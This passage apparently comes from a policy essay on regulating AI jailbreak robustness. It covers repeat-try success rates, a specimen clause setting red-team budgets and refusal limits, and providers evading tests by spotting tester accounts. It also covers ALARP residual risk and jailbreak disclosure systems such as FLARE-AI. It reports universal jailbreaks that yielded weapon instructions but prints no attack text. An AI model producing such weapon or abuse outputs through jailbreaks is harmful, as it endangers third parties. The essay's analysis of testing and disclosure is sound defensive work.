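The nudification ban doesn't apply to software flaws, so suppose instead that the wording makes an image generator undress a photographed stranger once in twenty tries. A user who tries twenty times will probably get the picture, and so will the next user, which makes the outcome reproducible in any ordinary sense. The recitals in the European Union's regulation require safeguards to reduce the likelihood sufficiently "in each specific case", which suggests that a provider could not excuse a known fault by showing that its filters stop almost all such requests on average. The provider would have to correct the fault once someone reported it.

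The cases differ most over the weaker models, which help Heron's developer under the Code and perhaps in court, but would not help the image provider at all. I think both results are right, because a second copy of public information gives an attacker little, whereas each new picture injures the person in it, even if many other apps could have made it.

The comparison becomes risky when developers choose what to compare their models with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use inconsistent baselines, and warns of a "boiling frog" effect in which the total risk grows undetected. If each new model is allowed to help an attacker 10% more than the previous one, the help more than doubles after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1), although no single release looks alarming. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every model with the same list of tools, fixed on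 a given date.

The parties may also disagree about whether the jailbreak exists. If the reported wording works 5% of the time, a developer that tries it twenty times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing it work, and may conclude that the report was wrong. The developer needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) sensibly recommends that reports include how often the bad output appears.

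### What a workable clause has to specify

A clause should define each harm narrowly and require a separate result for it, because an average across harms can hide a complete failure on one.

The clause then needs to specify an attacker and a budget. The budget should include both hours of skilled work and model fees, because an attacker with good software can replace one with the other.

The right measure depends on who is using the model, so a single "robustness score" would be wrong for at least two of these three cases. For weapons, testers could check whether a skilled team finds a reliable jailbreak within its budget. For intimate images, they could try wordings that circulate online, as ordinary users do, and count the pictures that result. A suicidal teenager may not be attacking the model, so the best measure there is how often the model gives information about suicide methods late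 in a long conversation.

The clause should limit false refusals, as China's standard does, but have someone other than the provider write and run the tests.

The clause should also require repairs. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will succeed, and judge a system largely by how well its developer deals with them. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 took almost three weeks, so a realistic deadline for a repair is probably days or weeks, with access restricted until then if the danger is severe.

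Finally, the numbers need an expiry date. A budget of 100 hours may be demanding this year and trivial after someone automates the search.

### A specimen clause

The following clause covers one kind of harm, on a service that the provider runs itself.

The following rule is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A provider may offer a hosted model to the public only if its safeguards resist attempts to obtain instructions for chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards pass if three test teams, each using ordinary customer accounts, 100 hours of skilled work and $10,000 in model fees, find no method that produces usable instructions for 30% or more of the authority's secret requests. The same system, on the same settings, must refuse no more than 2% of the authority's secret harmless questions about chemistry and biology. The authority chooses the teams and pays them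 from a levy on providers. A provider must acknowledge any report of a method that defeats its safeguards within three working days. If the method gives more help than the tools listed in the annex, the provider must block it or restrict access within 14 days. The numbers and the annex expire after 18 months unless the authority renews or replaces them.

A small model that contains no useful information about weapons would pass without any filters, because no method could get usable instructions from it. If the jailbreak that works one time in twenty concerned a chemical instead of a software flaw, the provider would have to acknowledge the report but would not have to fix the fault, provided that the annex listed the weaker models.

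The worst ambiguity is in paragraph 2, which doesn't limit how many times a team may try each request. Suppose a method has a 5% chance of working each time it is tried, whatever the request. With one try per request, it succeeds on about 5% of requests and the model passes, but with twenty tries it succeeds on about 64% and the model fails. A drafter could easily miss this ambiguity, but a company's lawyers would notice it. The clause should fix the number of tries, perhaps at twenty, since a real attacker can also repeat a request.

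Three teams are also too few. If each had a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak, all three would fail one time in eight, and a weak model would pass. With ten teams, the chance that all of them fail drops to about one in a thousand. Hiring ten teams would cost $100,000 in fees and take 1,000 hours of work, which is manageable for a large developer but may not be for a start-up.

"Skilled" is also vague, which favours the provider because incompetent testers find nothing. The authority could require each team to qualify first by finding a jailbreak in a practice model with a known weakness. Judging whether an output contains "usable instructions" needs a panel of chemists and biologists with a written marking guide, and the panel members will sometimes disagree.

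A provider that wanted to cheat could recognise the testers' accounts and apply stricter filters to them, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Testing from ordinary accounts makes this harder, and the authority could repeat some requests later from new accounts. A provider could also claim that its product is not available to the public by calling it a "preview" for selected customers, even if it invited a million of them, so the law would have to define "the public" by the number of users.

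Paragraph 5 has a loophole that matters more in practice. The provider could block the exact wording in a report and leave every paraphrase working. To prevent this, the authority could give a tester the original method and ten hours to get it working again, and accept the repair only if the tester fails. Passing this test would show that the provider had blocked more than the reported wording, but not that the safeguards resist a completely different method.

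### How much risk may remain

The 30% threshold in the specimen clause allows a jailbreak that works on 29% of requests. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, since testing alone can't settle it.

European lawmakers have argued about this problem in another part of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable. Taken literally, the requirement never lets a provider stop reducing risks, because one more test or filter is always possible.

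They cited the example of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh costs, and the revised European version left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the cost calculations in a separate document, so the strict wording had encouraged companies to hide a judgement they were still making.

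Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which explicitly allowed for reasonableness and cost. The final Act is a compromise. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads this as a version of the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That reading would make the Act workable, although "technically feasible", taken literally, leaves out cost.

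ALARP developed from a 1949 English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of a precaution, and may omit the precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, not merely greater than it.

Take the image service described earlier, which still produces 2,000 abusive images a month despite its filter. Suppose three further filters are available:

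| Filter | Images prevented per month | Monthly cost | Cost per image prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,500 | $150,000 | $100 |
| Third | 400 | $4 million | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 50 | $40 million | $800,000 |

No reasonable regulator would call $100 grossly disproportionate to the harm of such an image, so the service has to install the second filter. Many would excuse it from installing the fourth. Opinions will differ about the third, and the answer depends on how much a society is willing to spend to spare someone this abuse. A regulator should also count false refusals against a filter, since it may block lawful pictures.

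A company shouldn't make that judgement alone. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that such decisions need civic legitimacy, through detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. For the image service, those people would include anyone whose photographs users have already abused, and artists and sex workers who lose lawful uses when filters are too strict.

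ALARP is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, observes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. Any precaution would then look worthwhile, however expensive. The paper presents ALARP as a way to ease this problem, because a developer can stop reducing the risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But the developer still has to estimate the harm to compare it with the cost, and could use a safeguard's high cost as an excuse for accepting a very large risk.

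For weapons, a regulator should therefore also set a ceiling on the remaining risk. If a model exceeds it, the developer must not release the model, even if it can't afford or invent better safeguards. Below the ceiling, ALARP can determine how much more the developer has to do. The Code already has something like a ceiling, but developers set their own.

Teichmann places the Act's original bans in the zone of intolerable risk, where no reasonable protection would be enough. The nudification ban is on the same list but doesn't belong in that zone, because it allows general image generators that have adequate safeguards. In effect, lawmakers put a rule about acceptable risk inside a prohibition, which is why the ban needs guidance on how many images are too many.

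### Getting reports to the people who can repair the fault

A repair deadline starts only when the developer learns of the fault, and outsiders often have no good way to report one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. Only eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them. The true position may be somewhat better, because some companies that said nothing about jailbreaks may still accept reports of them, and the study couldn't see private programmes.

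Developers have reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google stated that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fixing it completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are not separate faults that it can fix directly, and Meta excluded results that nobody can reproduce consistently. GitHub accepted some low risks to keep its product usable. OpenAI has a point, but Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 shows that a developer can block a reported technique without solving the general problem. Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable when the output is a rude joke, but not when it is instructions that the user can use against somebody else.

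In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what happens when a researcher tries to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's main route was a thumbs-down button, which gave him and Gleave no way to describe a method or find out what happened to it. As head of FAR.AI, Gleave has a professional interest in better channels, but anyone with an account can easily check his complaint.

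OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed could help a terrorist, but the agreements go much further. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. It is also unclear whether researchers may tell a competitor that the same jailbreak works on its model. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no such agreement and allows researchers to inform other companies.

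Developers may also have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a record that a company knew about a danger can help a plaintiff prove negligence. Under the California decision in *Ault*, plaintiffs can even use the repair as evidence in a strict liability case. Legislators could reverse this incentive by making failure to acknowledge a report an offence, and by preventing plaintiffs from using a prompt repair as evidence of a defect. However, the second change would deprive families like the Raines of a useful way to show that a safer design was possible.

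Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks from researchers, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. Developers would have a limited time to make repairs before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay the researcher from a fund that developers supply, and publish how long each developer took to make repairs. Software companies have had a similar arrangement since 1988 in the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Myers, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, reported that researchers were already discussing a pilot of a similar idea, a Disclosure Coordination Center.

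Part of this reporting system now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and a researcher whose jailbreak worked on several models had to fill in several of them. The FLARE-AI system replaces these with one form with six required fields and sends the result to whichever developers, security bodies and databases the researcher selects. Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate route, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

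Developers who advised the team wanted more detail than most researchers like to supply, including the model's version, how the user reached it and the country. They need this detail because a jailbreak may work through one product and fail through another that uses the same model. Security researchers worried that long forms would discourage people, and that reports of slight variations on one jailbreak would flood the system. To keep the form short, FLARE-AI shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. The researchers suggested using software that recognises similar reports to deal with the variations.

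A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI does not store reports itself, but a clearinghouse that grades and tracks them would have to, and would need security strong enough to protect them.

Specialists at the CERT centre review the reports that FLARE-AI sends there and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But when the tool launched in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool also doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. A law with a repair deadline could fill both gaps by requiring developers to accept reports in a common format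 and by counting the deadline from the day a report arrives, even if no one at the company has opened it.
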